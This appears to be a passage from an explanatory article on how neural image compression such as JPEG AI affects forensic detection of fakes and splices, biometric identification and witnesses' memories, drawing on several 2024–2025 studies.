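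Neural codecs also interfere with the tools examiners use to find fakes. Conventional JPEG leaves regular traces in its rounded cosine weights. Suppose a first save rounds a weight to a multiple of 5, and a second save divides it by 3 and rounds again. Ignoring small errors in between, the stored number can be 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 or 10, but never 1, 4, 6 or 9. If one part of a picture has these gaps and another does not, someone may have pasted the second part in. JPEG AI rounds the numbers in its latent representation instead, so it does not create this pattern and can obscure the one left by an earlier save.

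Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI Going to Change Image Forensics?*, tested leading detectors of wholly generated images and of splices (pasted areas) on pictures compressed with JPEG AI. Both kinds of detector became less accurate, because the codec leaves traces similar to those left by image generators and splicing. A detector can therefore flag a genuine photograph as fake.

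Even a moderate rise in false alarms could make a detector nearly useless. Suppose that one picture in 100 is fake and that the detector catches 90% of fakes. If it also flags 1% of genuine pictures, about 48% of flagged pictures are fake. If neural compression raised the false alarm rate to 20%, that share would fall to 4%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a detector's warning about a JPEG AI picture would be weak evidence of tampering. Cannas and colleagues urge researchers to include JPEG AI images when they build and test detectors.

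An examiner who knows that a picture was compressed with JPEG AI can allow for invented detail. In *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, Bergmann, Brand and Rieß (2025) propose three ways to identify such pictures. One uses correlations between the colour channels that the codec's preprocessing introduces. Another compresses the picture again and measures how much it changes, since each round of JPEG AI compression alters a picture less than the one before. The third uses traces of rounding in the latent representation to separate real photographs compressed with JPEG AI from generated images. A forensic analyst can interpret and explain all three, which is an advantage in court over a detector that returns only a score. However, they show only that a codec has processed the picture, not whether any digit in it is false.

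The effect of neural compression on identification depends on the feature being compared. In *Trustworthy Compression?* (2024), Bergmann, Moussa and Rieß tested neural codecs on images that police use to identify people. Strong compression could badly affect iris recognition, while fingerprint recognition was fairly robust. Iris recognition programs compare fine texture, which a codec can replace with other realistic texture, whereas fingerprint ridges are larger and more regular. The loss of detail was easiest to see in pictures of tattoos and fabrics. The researchers conclude that many biometric tasks remain possible after neural compression, but they advise caution with very small files in sensitive work.

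### Altered pictures and witnesses' memories

An altered picture can affect a trial even if the jury never sees it, because a witness may already have seen it. McCullough excluded the Puloka video partly because it could lead to "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", according to the ruling as quoted by Gizmodo.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested a related effect in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024): whether AI-altered pictures can cause false memories. They showed 200 people a set of pictures, later showed them either the same pictures or versions that AI had edited, animated or both, and then asked them about the originals. People who had seen animated versions of edited pictures reported about twice as many false memories as those who had seen the originals again, and were more confident in them.

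The researchers changed the pictures deliberately and asked participants about photographs, not events they had lived through. An upscaler's errors are usually smaller, and nobody has measured whether they affect eyewitnesses in the same way. Police can easily reduce the risk by taking a witness's account before showing any picture, showing only the original recording afterwards, and keeping a record of which images the witness has seen. If a witness has already seen a sharpened version online, as many people did after the Minneapolis shooting, excluding that version from the trial cannot restore the witness's earlier memory.
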